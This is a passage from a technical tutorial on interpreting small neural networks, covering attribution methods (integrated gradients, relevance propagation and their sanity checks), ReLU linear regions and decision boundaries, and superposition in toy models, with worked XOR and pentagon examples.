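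Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, compares the input x with a baseline x′, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the difference:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the XOR output rises to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0. The gradient for each input is +1 on the first half of the line and −1 on the second, so the two halves cancel and both inputs score 0.

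| Method | Question it answers | Scores at (1, 1) | Left to the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | How would the output change if this input rose slightly? | (−1, −1) | Not counted |
| Gradient times input | What is this input's term in the linear formula that applies here? | (−1, −1) | +2 |
| Basic relevance rule | How much of the output reaches this input when each unit divides its share by contribution? | (−1, −1) | +2 |
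| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | How much of the change in output since the baseline belongs to this input? | (0, 0) | None |

### Why the scores differ without a mistake

Each of these scores correctly measures something different. Raising either input slightly from (1, 1) lowers the output, and the output at (1, 1) is the same as at (0, 0). The gradient depends only on the linear formula at the input itself, whereas integrated gradients also counts the rise in output along the path to that input.

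The relevance scores also depend on how the bias is treated. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's relevance to be shared among the inputs. If x1 and x2 each take half of the +2, their scores become (0, 0), the same as for integrated gradients.

The scores from integrated gradients depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), where the output is 1, the scores are (0, −1), because only x2 changes and the output falls by 1. This describes the role of x2 better than a baseline of (0, 0) does, but it gives x1 no role. The network answers "no" because both inputs are on, and separate scores for each input can't show that the reason is the combination.

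The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, which are requirements that a good score should meet. One axiom, completeness, requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). Another, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Integrated gradients satisfies both, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that relevance propagation does not satisfy the second. But the axioms aren't enough on their own, because each proof that they single out integrated gradients also fixes the class of methods and the path from baseline to input in advance, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out.

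### Evidence for a 4 and against a 9

The digit heatmaps of Bach and colleagues show where the relevance rule is useful. In an image of a 4, the empty space at the top was strong evidence for a 4. When they mapped the evidence for a 9 instead, the same space counted against a 9, because a 9 would have a stroke there closing the loop. In an image of a 3, the middle stroke was evidence for both 3 and 8, while the gaps on the left were evidence for 3 and against 8.

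Empty space could receive a score only because ink was coded as 1 and background as −1. If the background were 0, as is common for MNIST, the factor x(i) would give every background pixel a score of 0, and the heatmap would not show the gap in the 4. Integrated gradients likewise gives a score of 0 to any pixel that equals the baseline.

The ReLU and tanh networks gave similar heatmaps, but those from the network trained for only 10,000 steps spread over larger areas. In the smallest network, the heatmap for a wrong class often marked strokes where digits of that class usually have ink. For example, part of a 2 counted as evidence for a 6, but the 2's upper arc counted against a 6 and outweighed that evidence. These are interpretations of selected examples, though Bach and colleagues also tested the scores by changing pixels.

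### Deep Taylor decomposition

The basic rule is one of many that conserve relevance. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) looked for a more principled choice. They call a heatmap consistent if its scores add up to the output and none is negative. If the output is 0, every score must then be 0, so any consistent method gives (0, 0) at the XOR input (1, 1).

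Consistency alone guarantees little. Montavon and colleagues note that giving every pixel an equal share of the output is consistent, and so is giving everything to the first pixel. Their method starts from a root point x̃, an input similar to x for which the output is 0, and scores each pixel by

R(i) = (x(i) − x̃(i)) × ∂f/∂x(i), with the gradient taken at x̃

This is the first-order part of a Taylor expansion. Finding a good root for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so deep Taylor decomposition finds one for each unit separately and passes the results back layer by layer.

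The choice of root determines the rule for dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs. If inputs can take any value, the nearest root leads to the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared incoming weights. If inputs can't be negative, a root within that range leads to the z⁺ rule, which divides relevance in proportion to x(i) w(i,j) and ignores negative weights. For pixels with fixed lower and upper limits, the zᴮ rule takes both into account.

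At the XOR input (1, 0), the output is 1, and the z⁺ rule passes all of it to h1. The w² rule then gives each input 0.5, although x2 is off, because it uses the root (0.5, −0.5), which isn't a possible pair of pixel values. The z⁺ and zᴮ rules assign 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

Their first test network received an image of two MNIST digits side by side. It had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. It added up the activations of 400 ReLU units, and training kept all their biases at or below zero so that the theory applied. Squared gradients marked the digits unevenly and put much of the relevance at the empty edge of the image. The w² heatmaps were blurred and slightly misaligned with the digits. The zᴮ heatmaps were also blurred, but covered the whole digit. A deeper network, with a second layer of 400 ReLU units, gave similar results.

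Montavon and colleagues judged the heatmaps' appearance by eye, and a viewer would like to see the whole digit covered whether or not the network uses all of it. Their measurements confirmed that the values in deep Taylor heatmaps were positive and added up to the output, exactly or nearly, but the rules were designed to ensure this.

Requiring positive scores can hide an input's negative effect. In the XOR network at (0.6, 0.6), the output is 0.8 and the z⁺ rule gives each input a score of 0.4, although raising either input would lower the output. The scores also depend on how the network is built. Suppose we add two copies of the unit ReLU(x1), with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. They cancel, so the function stays the same. But the z⁺ rule ignores the copy with the negative weight, so the scores change from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.53, 0.27).

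### Randomising the weights or the labels

Digits are familiar, so a heatmap that follows the outline of a 3 looks right even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the first, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, a heatmap that explains what the network learned should change.

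They used convolutional networks and an MLP with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 ReLU units, which reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST. They compared heatmaps mainly by rank correlation, once with signed scores and once with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike.

The gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, failed the first on every network, including the MLP, because its heatmaps stayed the same even when all the weights were random. It sets negative values to zero whenever it passes the gradient back through a ReLU. At the XOR input (1, 1), it discards the −2 that comes back to h2 and returns (1, 1). Changing h2's output weight from −2 to −1 makes the network compute OR instead of XOR, but the scores are still (1, 1).

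Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the same results for the MNIST MLP and were harder to judge. After randomisation, their heatmaps still looked like the digit, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In the test with shuffled labels, the signs also changed while the shape of the digit remained.

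The zeros in the background explain much of this. Suppose a fifth of the pixels contain ink, all equally dark, and two heatmaps have completely random scores there and 0 everywhere else. On average, the rank correlation between the heatmaps is then about 0.98 for absolute values and 0 for signed scores. Adebayo and colleagues showed the effect by multiplying images by random numbers instead of a gradient. The products still looked like the images.

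### How to score such a test

Whether integrated gradients fails therefore depends on the measure. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to an earlier version of Adebayo and colleagues' work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They drew integrated gradients for MNIST digits as the layers became random, and printed the sum of the scores under each picture. The sum approximates the difference in output between the digit and a black image. Rescaling each heatmap to the same range removes this information. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled them, arguing that viewers usually can't see the sum anyway. This argument is reasonable for a test of the pictures, but weaker for a test of the scores used to draw them.

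In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that good scores should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the weights are randomised. They prove that heatmaps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result on a common similarity measure, because two samples of noise are unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may help them pass this test.

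They also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so its score should stay low. This argument applies to MLPs too, though their experiments used convolutional networks.

The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) analyses the test in terms of cause and effect, with the task influencing both the trained network and the images used for the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general. The method may produce plausible pictures from random weights only for the network and task tested.

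The randomisation test is most convincing as a way to rule out methods, such as guided backpropagation, for finding faults in a trained network. Passing it is weak evidence for a method, since noise also passes. Researchers still use absolute values when they run the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, does so and reports low correlations after randomisation for a vision transformer. On images with many zeros, a low correlation is at least harder to achieve with absolute values than with signed values.

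### Deleting the marked pixels

A deletion test changes the image instead of the network, removing the pixels with the highest scores first and measuring how quickly the output falls. Bach and colleagues removed a pixel by flipping the sign of its value, which turns ink into background and background into ink.

On average across all ten digits, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first soon lowered the output for the correct class, and another class eventually had the highest output. Flipping pixels with scores near zero had a much slower effect. When Bach and colleagues flipped only high-scoring background pixels, images of a 3 turned into an 8, which supports the claim that the gaps were evidence for a 3. They acknowledge that digits are a slightly favourable test for their method, because networks learn digits well and probably use much the same shapes as people do.

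The main weakness is that the altered images are unlike the training data. When Bach and colleagues tried to turn a 4 into a 9 by flipping the pixels that counted against a 9, they got a noisy blob on a stick, and the output for 9 rose only moderately. If an output falls on such an image, the deleted pixels may have been important, or the network may respond unpredictably to strange images. Replacing a patch with a blurred copy, as Binder and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

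Which method does better in a deletion test also depends on how many pixels are deleted. At the XOR input (1, 1), setting one input to 0 raises the output by 1, as its gradient-times-input score of −1 predicts. By the same scores, setting both to 0 should raise the output by 2, but it stays at 0, as integrated gradients predicts.

Comparisons on large networks also disagree. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a deletion test, although guided backpropagation had done badly when they randomised the weights. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) deleted or inserted features in one layer and measured the effect on features in a later layer. Integrated gradients was the most faithful of the methods they compared. This doesn't contradict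 Binder and colleagues' result, which concerns pixels rather than hidden features. Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, so their ranking may not hold for a digit MLP.

### An impossibility result

People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither conclusion is safe for a large group of methods. The theorem has three main premises:

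- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
- The possible networks include enough functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks do.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of x in which one wants to predict the output.

The first premise holds for integrated gradients and for SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. It doesn't hold for plain gradients, because they aren't complete.

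Two functions of one input show the idea of the proof:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 for both functions. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g. The score reflects the function's total change between the baseline and the input, so adjusting the function far from x can produce any score, whatever the function does near x.

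So for any two kinds of local behaviour, there are two networks with the same score, one showing each kind. If a rule based on the score is guaranteed to recognise the first kind with a probability of 90%, it can't be guaranteed to recognise the second with more than 10%. Guessing without the score would do as well. This result doesn't apply to the gradient when changes to the input are small enough, because the gradient measures the effect of exactly those changes.

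Like the theorem on preferred inputs by Geirhos and colleagues, this one concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, which used small ReLU networks, the gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, including MNIST, every method did about as well as guessing, but those networks were convolutional and each input was a single pixel, which seldom matters much alone.

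Integrated gradients remains valid as an account of the difference from the baseline, but the result shows that users often have a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the network directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a relevant effect of ten pixels with over 90% probability, if one knows a limit on how steep the function can be. This is a practical alternative for a small MLP.

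*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and recommends scoring groups of inputs instead of individual ones. A group score would suit XOR, where the two inputs together cause the "no" at (1, 1).

### One input, and no account of the hidden units

A heatmap applies only to the input it was made for. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 0) for the XOR input (1, 0), which suggests that the network responds to x1. For the input (0, 1) it gives (0, 1), which suggests that the network responds to x2. A reader needs both results, and the scores of (0, 0) for the input (1, 1), to suspect that the inputs interact. Even then, the scores for (1, 1) are the same as they would be for a network whose output is always 0.

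A heatmap also doesn't show what the hidden units represent. Relevance propagation calculates a value for each hidden unit as it works back to the inputs, and the values of 2 and −2 at (1, 1) show that h1 and h2 cancel. The weights and bias of h2 show that it responds only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1, but the relevance values don't.

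## Drawing the function itself: regions and decision boundaries

A heatmap covers a single input example. If a network has only two input variables, one can instead draw its response at every point of the input plane. For networks with more input variables, one can still draw an exact picture on a flat slice through the input space if the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is.

### Colouring the whole input plane

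TensorFlow Playground trains small fully connected networks in a web browser. It draws each unit as a small square representing the input plane, and colours every point (x1, x2) by the unit's response there (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017, *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*). A larger square shows the network's output in the same way. Blue marks positive values and orange negative ones, and a stronger colour in the output square means a more confident prediction (TensorFlow, *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*).

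Pictures of this kind would distinguish the two hidden units of the XOR network, unlike difference images, preferred inputs and drawings of incoming weights. Both squares would be blank at the lower left and darken towards the upper right, but the blank area would end at the line x1 + x2 = 0 for h1 and at x1 + x2 = 1 for h2. The output square would show a diagonal ridge.

Users can watch the squares change during training. Smilkov and colleagues point out that redundant units are easy to find, because an early unit's square sometimes already separates the classes. Users can also add inputs such as the product x1x2. With that input, XOR needs no hidden units, since y = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 gives the right answer in all four cases.

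*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, May 2026) shows the steps of training instead of the function. It draws a fully connected network as a diagram, with green pulses for activations moving forward and red pulses for error gradients moving back. Each weight changes once the error signal has reached its unit, and the user can read the current equation of every unit. An optional setting draws larger weights as thicker lines to show which connections have the most influence, but in a ReLU network, line thickness has the scaling problem described earlier.

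Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students, all of whom had already studied neural networks, to try NeuroViz and six other tools for five to seven minutes each. On a standard usability questionnaire, NeuroViz averaged 80.97 out of 100 and TensorFlow Playground 77.82, but the difference was not significant. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks, but this question covered all seven tools. The study measured usability, workload, trust and perceived understanding, but didn't test whether the students understood training better afterwards.

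### Why a ReLU network has linear regions

As long as a change in the input doesn't switch any unit on or off, each ReLU either passes on its pre-activation or outputs zero. The network then only calculates weighted sums of weighted sums, which are equivalent to one weighted sum plus a constant. A linear region is a set of inputs that share the same on/off code for the hidden units. The XOR network has three:

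| Region | Units that are on | Output y | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 < 0 | None | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 < x1 + x2 < 1 | h1 | x1 + x2 | (1, 1) |
| x1 + x2 > 1 | h1 and h2 | 2 − x1 − x2 | (−1, −1) |

Neighbouring formulas agree where the regions meet. On the line x1 + x2 = 1, for example, both give 1, so the surface has a crease there but no jump. Two units could have four on/off codes, but h2 can't be on while h1 is off, because x1 + x2 would have to be both above 1 and below 0. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, found the same three bands and impossible fourth code in an almost identical network.

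For a network with any number of layers, let Q(l) be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit of layer l that is on, and 0 everywhere else. If W(L) holds the output weights, the slope in a region is

W(L) Q(L−1) W(L−1) … Q(1) W(1)

In the middle band of the XOR network, Q(1) keeps h1 and removes h2, and the product is (1, 1). Where both units are on, Q(1) changes nothing and the product is W2W1 = (−1, −1). This product is the slope that a gradient heatmap shows, so the heatmap is constant within a region and can change abruptly at the edge. The regions and the on/off codes that define them don't depend on how the units are scaled.

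### Cutting a slice layer by layer

Finding every region is feasible only for small networks. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted about 5 million regions on average in networks with five inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units. For a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, they stopped the search after 8 million regions. Humayun and colleagues' SplineCam avoids this problem by calculating only the regions that cross a chosen two-dimensional slice.

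The switching lines of the XOR network are parallel, so a network whose lines cross illustrates the method better:

g1 = ReLU(x1)

g2 = ReLU(x2)

g3 = ReLU(g1 + g2 − 1)

SplineCam works as follows:

1. **Choose a slice.** This is a polygon in a flat plane, such as the plane through three images p, q and r. Every point on that plane has the form p + s(q − p) + t(r − p), so the two numbers s and t are enough to locate it. In the example, the slice can be a square from −2 to 2 in both directions.
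2. **Cut it with the first layer's lines.** A first-layer unit switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero. These points form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in a space with more dimensions, and it crosses the slice in a straight line. The program calculates where the lines cross each other and the polygon's edges, joins neighbouring crossings, and searches for the closed loops that outline the pieces. In the example, the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 cut the square into quarters.
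3. **Find the linear formula in each piece.** The layer's activations have the form Ax + c, with a different A and c for each piece. In the example, (g1, g2) equals (x1, x2) at the upper right, (x1, 0) at the lower right, (0, x2) at the upper left and (0, 0) at the lower left.
4. **Project the next layer's lines back.** A unit with weights w and bias b switches where w·(Ax + c) + b = 0, which is a straight line within each piece. For g3, the line is x1 + x2 = 1 at the upper right, x1 = 1 at the lower right and x2 = 1 at the upper left. At the lower left, g3 is always off.
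5. **Cut the pieces along these lines,** and repeat from step 3 for each remaining layer.

The example ends with seven regions. The switching line of g3 runs up along x1 = 1, turns at (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1), and turns again to follow x2 = 1 to the left. In terms of g1 and g2, it is the straight line g1 + g2 = 1. It bends in the input plane only where it crosses a line from the first layer, because the formula for g1 and g2 changes there.

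A decision boundary forms in the same way. In the last hidden layer, the points where the output equals the cut-off lie on one hyperplane, as do the points where two classes have equal scores. The earlier layers bend this hyperplane when it is projected back to the input. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows a winding boundary between two kinds of cat that is a single hyperplane folded by the four earlier layers of a convolutional network.

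Gaines and Bi note that the folded hyperplane can also cross itself or split into separate parts. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5, the XOR boundary is the single line h1 − 2h2 = 0.5 in the hidden layer but two parallel lines, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5, in the input plane.

The result is exact apart from rounding errors, whereas testing a grid of points can miss a region narrower than the grid's spacing. Humayun and colleagues took 134 seconds to find 132,569 regions in a slice for a network with 1,000 hidden units and 8,002 inputs. That network had random weights and only one hidden layer, so the picture consists of straight lines. Deeper networks take more work because the program has to calculate new lines for every piece. For a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, finding about 1,000 regions took around seven minutes.

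### What the slices show

Humayun and colleagues examined a Fashion-MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 50 units. SplineCam gives the exact position of the decision boundary, so they could pick images that lie on it. Images from the boundary between tops and trousers had recognisable features of both, which they took as a sign that the network had learned a good boundary there.

This is weak evidence because every image in the slice is a mixture of the three images that define it, so a point between a top and a pair of trousers would probably look ambiguous whatever the network had learned. An image on the boundary that clearly looks like one class is more informative. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, so the boundary was probably in the wrong place.

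For networks that represent shapes, the slice can cover the whole input space. Humayun and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture (width 256, depth 6) to return the distance from any point in an image to an outline, using a simple outline for one and a complicated outline for the other. The network trained on the complicated outline divided the image into many more regions, which gave its boundary more places to bend.

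A third network of the same size learned the surface of a three-dimensional rabbit. On slices through the rabbit, many units in the deeper layers had switching lines close to the surface, although only the output unit defines the surface. The network therefore seems to build up the shape over several layers.

A missing line is harder to interpret. In a smaller network that reproduced the brightness of an image, all ten first-layer units had lines crossing the picture, but only four of the ten units in the last hidden layer did. Humayun and colleagues saw this as a sign that not all units take an active part. But a unit without a line may be on everywhere in the picture and still affect the output. In the XOR network, h1's line only touches a corner of the square where both inputs are between 0 and 1, yet without h1 the network never outputs "yes".

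Statistics about regions also need a baseline. Humayun and colleagues found that regions in a slice had four corners on average, for both fully connected and convolutional networks. This average is only weak evidence about what the networks learned. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost any choice of weights, the regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average. For a two-dimensional slice, the limit is four sides, and in their experiments the average approached this limit as networks grew.

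The size of regions may be more informative. In fully connected MNIST networks with layers of 32 or more units, Humayun and colleagues found unusually small regions around some training images but not around test images. They suggest that the networks may have memorised these training images, though they looked at only 25 training images and 25 test images.

### Boundaries that move away from the data

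*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) used SplineCam to investigate massive activations, a few activations far larger than all the others in a layer. Researchers first noticed them in language models, but they also appeared in the study's fully connected MNIST network with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

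One study drew a slice through three images of digits at two stages of training. At the earlier stage, switching lines were dense around the images. Long after test accuracy had levelled off, the lines had moved away from the images towards the decision boundary. Over the same period, the network became more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

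The proposed explanation follows from the distance between a list of activations a and the hyperplane at which a unit in the next layer switches:

|w·a + b| / ‖w‖

For w = (1, 1) and b = −1, the distance is 0.7 when a = (1, 1) and about 71 when a = (100, 1). One very large activation can therefore move an input far from the switching points of many units at once, if the weights connecting it to those units are large enough. Small changes to the input are then less likely to switch any unit.

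To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activation entering the last layer of a trained network to zero. In a slice through that layer's input space, the number of regions rose from 3,083 to 4,558, and the lines became dense around the data points again.

This is good evidence that the large activation keeps the lines away, but the picture shows only one slice and has no comparison in which a different activation is set to zero. The study made that comparison for other architectures by counting the switching boundaries near each data point. In a small vision transformer, removing the four largest activations raised the count from 47.6 to 62.0, while removing four random ones left it nearly unchanged at 47.2. The share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 40% to 22% when the largest activations were removed, and to 39% when the random ones were.

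The result may not apply to plain fully connected networks. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections, massive activations still appeared in early layers but mostly did not persist through the network.

### How much one slice can tell

A slice through MNIST images shows two of 784 dimensions, and another slice through the same image may look completely different. The same happens in the XOR network, even when the slices are single lines. The output is always 1 along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so that slice shows no boundary, but along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the output rises to 1 and falls again, crossing the boundary twice.

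*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows several slices of a deep network's decision boundary near one image. The boundary is strongly curved in some slices and flat in another. In a slice along random directions, the boundary is very far from the image, as is common for networks with many inputs. A random slice can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is.

Areas that are separate in a slice may also be connected outside it. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found evidence that, in large image classifiers, a continuous path that stays within the class usually links two images with the same predicted class. Two separate areas of one class in a slice are therefore not good evidence that the network has learned two distinct kinds of example.

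Humayun and colleagues argue that a single slice may be enough for statistics about region size. They compared 20 randomly oriented slices of a convolutional network around each of five photographs. The average region size varied about ten times less between slices than individual region sizes varied within a slice. But averages tend to vary less than individual values, so the comparison may make the slices look more alike than they are. The comparison also doesn't cover the shape of the decision boundary.

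### Smooth activation functions

Sigmoid and tanh networks, including Hinton's family-tree network, have no exact linear regions, because the slope of each unit changes continuously. One can still colour the input plane, or a two-dimensional slice of a larger input space, but the decision boundary is generally a curve that one has to locate by sampling.

Another option is to replace the smooth function with short straight pieces. Humayun and colleagues did this in a network that first passed its inputs through sine and cosine functions. Using five pieces per wave hardly affected performance. The regions then describe the modified network exactly, but their edges depend on where the pieces meet. Balestriero and colleagues mention an extension of the theory to some smooth functions, which treats regions probabilistically instead of giving them sharp edges.

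### Regions and concepts

A region is defined exactly, but it need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Almost every MNIST image can have its own on/off code, so counting each region as a concept could give a network almost as many concepts as there are images.

Many of these regions do nearly the same thing. Sattelberg and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on MNIST. For each of its ten outputs, they collected the linear formulas that applied to the training images and sorted them into groups. They then classified each test image using the average formula of the closest group instead of its own:

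| Groups per output | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.79% |
| 10 | 92.31% |
| 100 | 94.34% |
| Original network | 96.03% |

A hundred formulas per output reproduce most of the network's accuracy, so its behaviour is much simpler than one would expect from the number of regions. But the groups can't replace the network, because finding the closest group for an image requires the network's own formula for that image.

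Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose groups of neighbouring regions as a better basis for interpretation than single units or directions. Moving in the same direction can have different effects in different regions. In the XOR network, moving in the direction (1, 1) raises the output in the middle band and lowers it beyond the line x1 + x2 = 1. Within a region the effect is constant, and neighbouring regions should usually have similar formulas.

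In convolutional image classifiers and language models, Black and colleagues found that the density of region boundaries reflected differences in meaning, and that groups of regions could have a single meaning where a direction had several. They acknowledge that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units and that regions are far harder to reason about than directions. They think using regions will be worth the difficulty only if it leads to better predictions of what a network does.

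## Features spread over several units: networks with more features than units

A direction in a hidden layer is a fixed mixture of the layer's units, such as 0.31 of one unit plus 0.95 of another. Researchers turned to directions because single units often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a website) and Korean text, so no short label fits it. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

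### Toy networks and how to draw them

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew the true features. An input x is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to pass x through a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct it:

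h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

Elhage and colleagues draw WᵀW as a heatmap with one row and one column per feature. The square in row i and column j shows how much feature j adds to output i, before the bias and the ReLU. A diagonal value near 1 means the network reconstructs the feature, and a value near 0 means it drops the feature. Values off the diagonal show interference between features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a strong diagonal on an almost empty background giving way to substantial values off the diagonal as a network packs in more features.

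A heatmap of W itself would be hard to interpret. These hidden units are linear, so rotating all the feature directions together changes every hidden unit's weights but not the output. The heatmap of WᵀW also stays the same, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O.

With only two hidden units, one can also draw each column of W as an arrow on a plane. For five features of unequal importance, the arrows depend on how rare the features are:

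| How often a feature is zero | Features stored | Arrangement of the arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | The 2 most important | At right angles |
| 80% of inputs | The 4 most important | Two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% of inputs | All 5 | A pentagon |

A network can represent two features in one dimension by giving them opposite directions. If h = x1 − x2, the outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) correctly recover x1 and x2 as long as only one feature is active. If both features have the value 1, h is 0 and so are both outputs.

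### Working the pentagon

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. If every arrow has length 1, each entry of WᵀW is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 for a feature with itself, 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the rest. With a bias of −0.309 on every output, the network gives:

| Features with value 1 | WᵀWx | Output after bias and ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
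| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias removes the positive interference, leaving a squared error of about 0.1. Without the bias and the ReLU, the error would be 1.5, more than the error of 1 from dropping the feature, so a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition.

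The worst error in the table occurs when features 1 and 3 are present together. The network's output contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, but not feature 1 or 3. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.618 in the direction of feature 2. The hidden activations are therefore the same as if feature 2 were present alone at a value of 0.618, and no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

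Superposition is worthwhile only if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features formed a regular pentagon when each was active on 5% of inputs. At that rate, two or more are active together on about 2% of inputs. If each were active on half of inputs, this would happen on 81% of them.

The trained arrows were somewhat longer than 1, which compensates for the negative bias. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, for example, feature 1 comes back as 1 instead of 0.691. But any feature below 0.31 comes back as 0.

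In larger networks, the arrows no longer fit on a plane. Elhage and colleagues instead calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

D(i) = ‖w(i)‖² / Σj (ŵ(i) · w(j))²

Here w(i) is the direction of feature i, ŵ(i) is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes i itself. For the pentagon, D is 1/2.5, or 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden units, values of D clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are at least partly specific to the toy model. Correlations between features also changed the arrangement. Features that occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

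### What a picture of one unit can miss

Suppose that the arrow for feature 1 points along the first hidden unit. The second hidden unit then has these weights from the five features:

0, 0.951, 0.588, −0.588, −0.951

Its top-activating examples would contain feature 2, feature 3 or both, even if the two were unrelated. The mixture 0.309h1 + 0.951h2 separates the two features better. It is 1 for feature 2 alone, 0.309 for feature 1 or 3 alone, and negative for either of the other two alone. One can sort inputs by this value and display them as for a single unit.

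This example makes units look less meaningful than they usually are, because its hidden layer is linear and any rotation of it works equally well. In an ordinary MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues tested this by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network with ten features and five hidden units. They drew each unit as a stacked bar with one coloured segment per feature, so a unit that responds to only one feature has a single segment.

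| How often a feature is active | What the five units store |
| --- | --- |
| 50% of inputs or more | One feature each |
| 20–50% | Three units have one feature each; the other two share three features |
| 5–8% | Eight features, with every unit mixed |
| 4% or less | All ten features, each on its own pair of units |

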